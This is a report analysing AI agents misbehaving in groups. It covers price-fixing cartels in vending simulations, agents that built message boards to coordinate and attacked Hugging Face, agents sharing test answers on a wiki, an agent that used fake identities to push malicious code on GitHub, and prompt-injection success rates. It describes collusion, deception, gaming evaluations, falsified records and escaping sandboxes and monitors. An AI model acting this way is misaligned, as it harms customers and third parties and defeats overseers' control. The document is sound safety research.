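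Many of the false claims may have been honest mistakes. Most concerned past events, such as whether an agent had made a payment, and agents often got these wrong even when they had read their bank records within the previous day. Li and colleagues also used a language model to check summaries of the agents' reasoning for intent. It found no clear intent to mislead in any of the 131 false claims that had summaries. Among the other misaligned emails, it found clear misaligned intent in 33 of 87, mostly cases of collusion. These are minimum figures because the summaries may omit some of an agent's reasoning, but they suggest that the agents deliberately proposed price-fixing much more often than they deliberately lied.

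In one typical email, Claude Opus 4.6 contacted a competitor running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Claude wrote that several operators had been discussing prices "to keep margins healthy for everyone", proposed $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and offered to share supplier contacts. In its reasoning, it planned this message alongside an order for more stock, as if both were ordinary business. The agreement would have crossed model families, so shared habits of thought cannot fully explain the behaviour. It is also not specific to Claude, as OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was among the models whose misaligned emails were largely explicit proposals to collude.

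Li and colleagues count an email as collusion if it proposes or signals coordination on prices, territories or output, whether or not anyone acts on it. This resembles competition law, under which an agreement to fix prices is illegal even if the parties break it. They use "tacit collusion" to mean a hint in an email that stops short of an agreement. They don't count an agent that independently matches a rival's price, so the sellers in Anthropic's game who had no communication channel would have scored zero. The study therefore measures written attempts to collude, not whether customers paid more.

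Agents did, however, keep 57% of the promises to send money or goods that were made in misaligned emails, compared with 32% of those in ordinary emails. Li and colleagues also compared each model's profits with and without competitors in the simulation. The average was $1,447 with competitors and $3,076 without. But a business with no competitors is a monopoly, so this comparison can't show whether prices in the Arena were higher than honest competition would have produced.

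Li and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.07) between a model's capability and its rate of misaligned emails. They measured capability by ranking 12 of the models by how much profit they made without competitors. With so few models, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The rate also covers all misaligned emails, so capability could still be linked to collusion in particular. The result does count against the hope that misconduct between agents will disappear as models improve.

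The behaviour of the other agent mattered more. If one of the last five emails from a competitor was misaligned, the odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high. For an agent that would otherwise send such a reply 10% of the time, this means about 15.5%. When Li and colleagues compared each agent only with itself, the odds ratio fell to 1.42, so differences between agents don't fully explain the association. An evaluation in which nobody offers the agent a deal could therefore underestimate how often it colludes. The finding is still a correlation, and an experiment that varied what competitors write would be better evidence.

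Agents that were running low on stock also sent more misaligned emails. Li and colleagues found that the increase came from manipulation, with no sign of more collusion or threats. A monitor that watches for agents in difficulty might therefore catch manipulation but miss collusion.

The odds of an email being misaligned fell by about 10% every 30 days over the simulated year. Li and colleagues suggest that agents may test their competitors early on and then settle into a routine, or that badly behaved agents may go bankrupt, though bankruptcies can't explain all of the decline. Collusion may also continue without the emails, because sellers who have agreed on a price and can see that everyone is charging it have little reason to keep writing about it.

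The classifications are also imperfect. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was one of the 13 models and had the highest rate of misaligned emails. Judges from Google and OpenAI gave similar overall rates of 11.5% and 10.4%. But when one of the researchers labelled a sample of 50 emails by hand and found seven misaligned, each of the three judges had flagged only four of those seven.

Whether agents appeared to treat models from their own developer differently depended on which judge labelled the emails. With Claude's labels, the odds of a misaligned email were about the same whether or not the two models shared a developer. With the OpenAI judge's labels, the odds were 1.71 times as high between models from the same developer. Even a clear result would not have shown whether copies of a model collude more, because the comparison counted lies and threats along with collusion.

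### What training one model can change

The best evidence that developers can reduce collusion by changing a single model comes from a series of Claude models in the same simulation. Futurism, a technology news site, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced this and other misconduct, such as lying and refusing to pay refunds, to training on business tasks and to training meant to make Claude resist adversarial agents. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

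Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still formed price cartels, though less often than its predecessors. Andon Labs no longer found the deception and power-seeking of the earlier models. Anderson's claim that the bad behaviour disappeared is therefore not quite right for collusion.

Even a partial reduction matters for whether single-model defences can protect a group, because collusion needs at least two agents and here the developer changed only how it trained one model. It didn't need to monitor the whole market, block emails or change the rules.

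However, Opus 4.8 was also worse at making money in the simulation, and a model that pursues profit less effectively might form fewer cartels for that reason alone. New models also usually differ from old ones in many ways, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the suspect training. A cleaner test would compare two models in the same markets that differ only in whether they had that training.

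Removing the training may also have weakened the model's defences. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic situations, including against prompt injection, although additional safeguards closed the gap in practice. This is consistent with training against adversarial agents having helped the earlier model, but it could have other causes. Anderson describes the general difficulty as keeping agents from being exploited without making them exploitative.

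The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that only Claude Fable 5 initiated price collusion in a test against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that in other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With samples this small, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten even if both models were equally inclined to form cartels.

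In one case, Fable 5 refused an invitation to join a cartel, writing that it could not enter any agreement to fix prices, while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. The rules Li and colleagues used would count the refusal as good behaviour and ignore the matching. A monitor that read only the emails would have found no problem, but customers might still have paid the cartel price. Matching a competitor's price is normally legal, so it would be hard to train a model never to do it.

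The phrase "plausible deniability" also appeared in Fable 5's reasoning. Anderson warns that if competitive training keeps rewarding profit, adding a language model to penalise misconduct may teach agents to hide it better. Fable 5's behaviour is what one would expect if this had happened, but doesn't show that it did.

### Cartels that don't hold

Agreements between different models often broke down. In simulated vending tests from July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 under pseudonyms. The three began coordinating prices after learning that their machines would be on the same busy street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 proposed or joined several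 such schemes and broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. It recognised that price-fixing could violate American competition law, but later proposed minimum prices and a division of products.

These agents were willing to collude but not very good at it. Opus 5 ended with the highest average balance, $11,182, so breaking its promises doesn't seem to have cost it much. In theory, the threat of retaliation sustains a cartel, but here it was evidently too weak. Customers benefit when a cartel collapses, so the number of agreements is a poor measure of harm. Relying on cartels to collapse would be a mistake, however, because an agent trained to keep its word would also be a more reliable cartel member.

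Training one model to compete could have an unusually large effect in markets. If three of the four sellers in the earlier example charge 18 and the fourth charges 11, all 100 customers buy from the fourth, and the others must cut their prices or sell nothing. A single agent can therefore protect every customer, provided that it has enough stock and customers don't strongly prefer the other sellers. To do so, it has to undercut the cartel, not just refuse to discuss prices.

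The people who choose the agents may prefer ones that collude. In the example, each member of a lasting cartel earns 200 per round, while sellers that compete until the price reaches 10 earn nothing. A business owner who compares two models by their profits could pick the one that colludes without knowing why it earns more. Developers compete for these customers, so they may be under some pressure to leave the colluding behaviour in.

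### Teaming up against restrictions

Agents could also collude against their operators, for example by helping each other escape the limits placed on them. Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, reports that Emergence AI ran eight simulations with leading models and concluded that agents can easily do this. The finding deserves caution because Emergence AI builds agent systems for businesses. Verdict, a business news site, reported that the company had already used an earlier simulation to argue for stronger guardrails than those built into models.

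Emergence AI ran five simulated towns for up to 15 days, each with ten agents. Four of the towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth ran on a mixture. The agents could steal, punch each other and set fire to buildings, and nothing enforced the towns' rules. In the town running on xAI's Grok, all ten agents died within four days. Each model had only one town to itself, so it is unclear how much of the outcome was due to the model and how much to chance.

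Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town from the published material, because the original software is not public, and ran it many times with a Grok model. They were testing a protocol they had designed, so they had a stake in the results. They found that runs with identical rules could turn out very differently. In two of their studies, a single character, whose goal rewarded conflict, committed 90% and 86% of the crimes. A town can therefore look lawless because of one agent's instructions, even if no agents collude.

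To show that agents escape restrictions by working together, a study has to compare them with the same agents working alone. If a single agent gets past a restriction in 5% of attempts, at least one of ten independent agents will succeed about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.4). So if a group of ten escapes in 40% of runs, cooperation may not have helped. A fair test would compare ten agents that can communicate with ten that can't, give both groups the same tools and number of attempts, and repeat each condition many times.

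## Incidents involving groups of agents in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented case of agents misbehaving as a group began in July 2026, during a partly broken test OpenAI was running to measure how well two of its models could hack. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but some of them found one another and attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues at Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation on 26 August. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) the same day.

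### How separate test runs became a group

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox without internet access, and some ran for days.

Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that in 30–40% of cases the specified weakness can't produce the flag. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks (22%). Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved.

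The sandboxes all connected to one repository, from which agents could install software. It did not isolate its users from each other, so agents could see traces of each other's activity and leave text for others to read. OpenAI's agents had been doing this in training since May, when an agent that was missing a file left a note asking others to upload it.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the agents' message board. On 27 June, a security alert led its responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the repository as a message board, and the responders advised that the run did not need to be stopped. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the repository. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later, agents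 had found another way to leave messages.

The main board began that evening. An agent had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that others were using the same repository, and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

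Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, 94% of them never used this board. Most of those that did had got stuck and gone looking for a way to cheat, so their later behaviour is a poor guide to what a typical agent in the test would have done.

### Orders, vetoes and sacrifices

Within hours, the agents worked out how to compute the flags without hacking anything. They did not simply submit them, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the computed flags would have passed.

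The group could not easily discover this mistake, because submitting an answer ended an agent's run and an agent that tried it could not tell the others what had happened. The agents were also copies of two models relying on the same paper, so pooling their work gave them more labour but no independent opinion. The group worked for several days and attacked another company on the basis of this false belief.

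The agents therefore set out to fool the scorer. About ten hours after the board began, another agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent it detailed notes and handed over the work. The new agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, which the recipients often divided up and passed on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to the coordinator.

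While it was active, the coordinator sent only about 10% of the assignments on the board, and other agents later led the attack on Hugging Face, so the group did not have a strict chain of command. Shutting down the coordinator would probably have slowed the group without breaking it up.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could own a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over, and the owner later thanked it. The rules didn't always work. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead because nobody had replied.

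On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name. At least 19 agents then adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. Before then, anyone able to write to the board could have posted orders in the coordinator's name. No outsider seems to have done so, but a single compromised agent could have tried to redirect a large part of the group.

Some of the work required agents to risk failing their own tasks. For example, an agent could arrange for information about the scorer to reach the board after its run had ended, but this might break its submission, and it would never see the result. The coordinator had other agents recruit volunteers, preferably ones with little budget left. One agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to delay it. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that its own score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds.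 The reluctant agent wrote that its gut feeling was not to throw away its remaining budget but that "continuity and fairness says go", and it apparently went ahead.

Many of the volunteers gave up little, since they often believed that they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag. The agent that first proposed reporting on the scorer in this way removed its own script minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task was too high. But at least one agent with a very large budget agreed to end its run early for the group.

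Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Nobody tested this by running the same agents without a board, but it is hard to dispute for the experiments on the scorer. An agent can't learn from what happens after its own run ends, so those experiments needed at least one other agent to receive the result.

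### Why agents joined the attack, and which ones refused

The attack grew out of the search for information about the scorer. The board's founder had noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might be useful. On 10 July, another agent found working login credentials that users had exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped their other work to join the attack. Participation rose from about 20% of the board's active agents to over 90%, with about 700 agents involved in total. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

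Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or credentials that others could share | 66 |
| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
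| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the agent had to hack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, while about 30% mainly sought solutions or other agents' records. Anderson describes the agents' goal as getting the answers to their evaluations, but many could already compute the flags and were trying to learn how to make them look legitimate.

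Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment, so obedience seems to have mattered less than sharing a problem with the other agents. This conclusion is tentative because Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully, and because an agent's stated reasons may leave out habits it acquired in training.

The agents knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In a check of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that thought the hacking was an intended part of the test. Some agents questioned whether the hacking was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did.

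There were a few refusals. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, but continued to use stolen credentials. A third wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and first asked for consent on the message board. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the third agent complied. Judging by its name, the agent that vetoed the email had also found the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face. These isolated cases don't show how often agents refuse. The veto does show that agents can use a message board to restrain each other as well as to spread misconduct, although here they only limited the methods used.

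Agents almost never considered telling a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six (at most 0.5%) in which an agent considered it, and none of those agents followed through. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, while others saw no way to report and did not look for one. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." In a few cases, agents treated the board as the authority to report to.

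A single report might have been enough to expose the attack. If each of 1,200 agents had a 0.5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would have been above 99%. But most of the agents were copies of one model, and none of them reported it. A company therefore can't assume that at least one agent in a large group will report misbehaviour.

### How far to trust this account

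OpenAI gave the investigators far more than outsiders usually get, including the agents' raw reasoning and a copy of the board. To test whether the records were complete, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They found the exact action for 93, and probably the right agent for six more. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, selected by OpenAI, had covered only about 30% of the activity. The larger set showed that agents had falsified small parts of their own records.

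The main weakness is that there was too much material for people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues found that the model made errors and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. This could make the agents' motives look better than they were, or their coordination more impressive. The investigators also can't rule out that the model lied to them.

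OpenAI could also redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. They acknowledge they were aware that they might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their claims.

The totals for messages and participants are therefore more reliable than the accounts of particular agents' reasoning. Hugging Face's own logs are also independent evidence of the attack, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the company recovered roughly 17,600 agent actions from them.

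The incident's implications for other agents are less clear. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained for persistence and collaboration. Some of this training took place while the earlier message boards were in use. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply during training. It believes this behaviour arose because training with an approved tool for talking to other agents taught the model that collaboration is useful.

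We therefore can't use the incident to estimate how often ordinary agents would seek each other out. But the other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, so the problem was not confined to one unusual model. OpenAI's explanation is also worrying if it is right, because many developers want agents that work well in teams. Training an agent to cooperate with its assigned peers may teach it to cooperate with any peer it finds.

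### Which single-model defence would have stopped the attack

OpenAI ran the agents without several safeguards that it uses in its products. It turned off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure what the models could do. OpenAI says the classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. But the assigned task was itself hacking, so the classifiers would presumably have flagged honest attempts too, and using them would have prevented the test as well as the attack.

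The standard instructions and software that surround OpenAI's models in its products might have done more. In preliminary experiments after the incident, they reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This is the best evidence here for a single-model defence. However, OpenAI does not mention a message board in these experiments, and an agent that behaves well alone may behave differently when hundreds of peers have already joined an attack. A hundredfold reduction from 700 attackers to seven would have made a break-in much less likely, but a few agents made the decisive discoveries, and one success could still have done serious harm.

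A per-agent monitor would probably have noticed the attack, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says an automated reviewer, which examines risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run tested. OpenAI has an interest in both claims and made them after it knew what to look for. It doesn't say how many false alarms these systems would have raised among tens of thousands of agents that had been told to hack something.

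Alerts also help only if someone acts on them. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders received an alert, traced it to the right test and identified the message board, but let the run continue. If they had made the same decision in July, better detection would not have helped.

Unlike the other safeguards, the sandboxes were in use, but they failed. They were separate from one another, but all depended on the same repository. A test of one agent in one sandbox might have shown only that it could leave text in the repository, which would seem harmless unless another agent read it. Proper isolation would have prevented both the board and the attack, but it would have required OpenAI to examine what the agents shared.

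Removing the unsolved tasks might have been the least disruptive precaution. It would have barely weakened the test, since a task that every model fails can't distinguish between models, and it would have removed the problem that led most agents to the board. However, OpenAI would have lost some very hard tasks that future models might solve.

OpenAI's safeguards did not end the attack. Most of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert about a separate incident. In that incident, agents running on a different internal model had found material the earlier agents left in the repository and used it to regain administrator access.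 This resembles the memory experiments of Das and colleagues, in which a note remained after the agent that wrote it was gone. Stopping every agent in a group is not enough if other agents can still find the group's notes and tools.

OpenAI has since tightened its network isolation and extended its monitoring. The attack is weaker evidence that safe agents can form an unsafe group than its scale suggests. Hundreds of trajectories contained conduct that a competent monitor should have flagged, so the harm did not arise from innocent actions alone. The attack is much better evidence that a group can turn scattered attempts at cheating into something far more serious.

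### Test answers on a German wiki

Another group of agents had already used a public website in a similar way. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 4 September 2026) describes about 18,000 posts on DSE Wiki, a German site for programmers that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. The agents that wrote the posts identified themselves as OpenAI's. They were allowed to read the web but not write to it, and found a way around this limit.

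The agents' tasks involved looking up facts online. An agent usually got five questions, with plenty of time for the first and very little for the rest, so help from an agent that had already seen the later questions could be very useful. The agents asked one another for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that they used 3,700 different names, which is about five posts per name. One agent may have used several names, so the size of the group is unknown.

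The posts began on 24 May as lists of links. According to a timeline by the software developer Willison (2026), a human moderator cleaned up some of them on 2 June, but the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. On 19 June, an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages and made a backup copy. Activity almost stopped on 22 June, a day after visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on the site.

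Von Arx and colleagues infer from this timing that OpenAI discovered the board and intervened. Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board* cites sources who told Reuters that the company had known about the activity for weeks without disclosing it. Visits from addresses linked to OpenAI peaked on 26 June, one day before the company's responders let the ExploitGym run continue. If Von Arx and colleagues are right, some people at OpenAI already knew that its agents were communicating on the board when others judged similar behaviour elsewhere tolerable.

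The wiki group was probably separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face, because it had different tasks and already had web access. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found traces of similar activity on 12 more websites, some of it from before and after the period covered by the original report. This makes it less likely that the activity was an isolated event.

Von Arx and colleagues could see what the agents wrote on the wiki but not their reasoning. They can show that agents shared answers, but not whether the agents thought this was forbidden, or how many considered it and decided not to. They also don't know whether the tasks were part of training or a test.

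If it was a test, the answer-sharing inflated the scores that developers use to decide which safeguards a model needs. Suppose an agent can answer a question correctly 20% of the time, and ten agents get the same question. If they all recognise and copy any correct answer, they will all be right whenever at least one of them is, which happens in 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of cases. The developer would then greatly overestimate what one agent can do. Agents could also agree to underperform and so lower the scores, though nothing suggests that these did.

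If the shared answers earned rewards in training, the effect could last longer, because the developer would be teaching the model to look for other agents. OpenAI thinks something similar happened with its research model.

### Notes left for later test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem with a model from another developer. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

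Most of the actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent. To solve its task, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It created false identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The same report describes collaboration between agents in separate runs. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. According to Steptoe, AISI's technical report calls the GitHub repository a shared "message board".

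This was much looser than the organisation behind the Hugging Face attack. AISI describes later agents picking up offers and leftovers, rather than hundreds of agents dividing up work. Some of the apparent cooperation also came from a single agent. Willison quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the agent set up a second account posing as a human who endorsed its code, so a reader on GitHub would have seen two people agreeing. Counting accounts can therefore overstate how many agents are cooperating, while counting separate sandboxes can understate it.

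The rate of nine runs in 43 (21%) is not a reliable estimate of how often a lone Mythos 5 agent would misbehave in the test. Some of the later agents may have acted as they did because they found what an earlier one had left. To measure the model's own tendency, a tester would need to remove these traces before each run or keep the runs from reaching the same sites.

Conditions in the test made misconduct more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to avoid social engineering. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the test ran without the safeguards against hacking that the company uses on its generally available models. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no permitted solution existed. But AISI notes that agents also misbehaved in some runs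 where they had everything they needed, so this error doesn't fully explain the misconduct. It is unclear whether or when the main agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

AISI and Anthropic have both since examined the model's alignment as well as the test's security. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) treats alignment failures as a contributing cause but insists that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model misbehaves. This seems right for groups of agents too. A better-aligned model would leave fewer harmful notes and follow fewer of them, but testers can't assume that a model is well aligned while they are still testing it.

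AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. AISI ended all the runs within an hour. A monitor reading each run as it happened could have caught the main agent much sooner, because that agent's run contained the false identities and the malicious code. Such a monitor would have been less likely to catch an agent that only left a helpful-looking note. Per-run sandboxes did not protect against the notes, because the agents could all read and write to the same public website.

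### An espionage campaign that people organised

In the remaining case, people set up the group of agents on purpose. Hackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and disclosed it that November. It calls the hackers GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors them. Anthropic estimates that AI agents did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

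The hackers falsely told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company. They also had the campaign divided into small technical jobs that looked routine, so the sub-agents did not see its whole purpose. This is close to the theoretical case of harm split into harmless parts, although the parts were not entirely harmless, since they included probing other people's computers, as authorised security testers also do.

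Claude sometimes exaggerated its results or reported login details that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its claims, which gave the victims a little protection. More reliable agents would remove this obstacle and serve people with bad aims better, so fixing the faults of individual agents may not always make a group safer.

Unlike the agents in the other three incidents, these had most of the usual safeguards of a commercial product. The hackers got past Claude's safety training, and Anthropic stopped them by investigating and banning their accounts. It could do this because it hosted all the agents and could examine their activity together. If the hackers had spread the jobs over several developers' models, each company would have seen only part of the campaign.

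### Who started the coordination, and how anyone found out

The four cases differ most in where the coordination came from.

| Incident | Who started the coordination | Whether an outside attacker controlled any agent | Main records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | An agent stuck on an impossible task | No sign of it | Message board, transcripts with reasoning, Hugging Face's logs |
| German wiki | Agents looking up facts online | No sign of it | The wiki's public edit history |
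| AISI test | An agent that left offers and instructions on GitHub | No sign of it | Network alert, transcripts, posts on GitHub |
| GTG-1002 | The hackers | Yes, they ran all the agents | Anthropic's records of their accounts |

None of these groups formed because an outsider had compromised one agent, which then infected the rest, so the incidents include no real counterpart to the experiments on self-copying prompt injections. The closest is the main agent in AISI's test, which planted instructions for other AI systems. Such attacks may still be important, since four incidents are very few and a successful attacker would try not to be noticed. But a defence that looks only for outside attackers would have missed three of the four.

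The word "compromised" also becomes hard to apply. Many agents on the Hugging Face board took on goals their operator had not given them, so they count as compromised by the definition used here. But they got these goals from other agents in the same position, which had nothing to gain by harming OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues note that the agents may have treated their peers' requests as instructions. If so, an agent needs a rule about whose requests it may follow, because checking whether the sender was malicious would not have helped.

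In all three groups that formed on their own, the agents were working on difficult tasks and had a place where they could leave text for others. Some of the tasks in the Hugging Face case were impossible, and some agents in AISI's test wrongly believed that theirs had no permitted solution. A developer can look for these conditions in advance without predicting what the agents will do. The conditions are also common outside tests. For example, if a company's agents all edit the same documents, they can leave messages for each other there, even if the company didn't intend it.

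What we know about each incident depends largely on which records survived. Investigators did not need the agents' reasoning to establish that 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, but they did need it to learn that most were after the scorer, that the agents knew they were exceeding their task, and that almost none thought of telling a human. For the wiki, outsiders have only the messages, so the same questions remain open. The messages survived the moderator's clean-up largely by luck, because the site kept old versions of most deleted pages.

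These incidents also give a distorted overall picture because they come from organisations that keep detailed transcripts and employ people who can interpret them. Three involved agents run by AI developers or a government institute, and the other took place on a developer's own service. Most businesses that use agents have fewer records and less expertise, so the absence of similar reports from them is weak evidence that nothing similar has happened. Incidents are hardest to investigate when the agents belong to different companies. Establishing who started something means tracing a message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that acted on it, and each company holds only its own part of that record.

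## How far defences on single agents protect a group

The agents in the Hugging Face and AISI incidents ran without several single-model defences, so we can learn little from them about how well these defences work in a group when all are switched on. Developers publish measurements of individual defences, but almost always from tests on one agent. How much protection carries over to a group varies a lot between defences.

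### Refusing a request from another agent

Safety training protects a group when one agent openly asks another for something harmful, because the second agent can see the harm in the request and refuse it, whoever is asking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model, gives refusal rates from September. Working as a coding agent without extra safeguards, the model refused 90.3% of malicious requests, such as requests to help create malware. It refused 85.7% of malicious tasks that involved operating a computer, such as collecting data without authorisation.

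These requests came from a user, so the rates may not hold for messages from another agent. A compromised orchestrator could claim, for example, that the user has approved a task. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify. A refusal also stops only the agent that refuses. In the consultancy experiments of Shen and colleagues, the other agents carried on.

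Safety training does not stop models from helping with requests that are harmless in isolation, and this is largely deliberate. Anthropic's coding test included 61 sensitive but permitted requests, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities, and the model helped in 98.4% of attempts. Anthropic counts this as a success because security teams need such help, but an attacker can get the same help by splitting a harmful job into requests like these.

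Training can also improve how agents treat each other when nobody asks for anything harmful. But in the experiments on cartels and team ethics, improvements in one Claude model didn't always carry over to later models or other tasks.

### Current prompt-injection rates

Developers have measured resistance to prompt injection in more detail than any other defence discussed here. The table gives Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1. The extra safeguards are prompt-injection filters and, in the browsing test, a classifier that can block dangerous actions.

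| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Success rate without extra safeguards | Success rate with them | Scenarios breached despite them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, newer attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer screen | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, also tried 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they tended to work on several models. The probability that an attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% in one attempt and 1.0% within 15. For Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer, the probability within 15 attempts was 9.2%, and for most of the others it was between 24% and 53%.

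The rates differ so much mainly because the attackers were different. Gray Swan trained both coding attackers, which were AI systems, on the same 40 scenarios it then used for the test. A real attacker rarely knows the target that well, and making 200 attempts would probably attract attention. The 12.80% rate is therefore a reasonable estimate for an exceptionally well-informed attacker, while the 0.1% rate is closer to what someone reusing known attacks could expect.

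The newer coding attacker succeeded only on requests that a misuse classifier had rerouted to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier rerouted about 64% of requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful injection. The classifier selected which requests each model received, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two, but it shows that one safeguard can weaken another. A group that mixes models is similarly vulnerable, since an attacker can enter through whichever model is easiest to inject.

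These rates are not for Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5.2, which was released on 9 November. Other developers have published less. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that OpenAI gave a single score for attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google had published no injection rates for its Gemini 3 models. Anthropic covered tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, but no developer in the comparison had a separate test for messages from other agents.

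### A thousand exposures

Suppose an injection succeeds in 0.5% of the cases where an agent reads one, and the cases are independent. Over 1,000 exposures, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993, or 99.3%.

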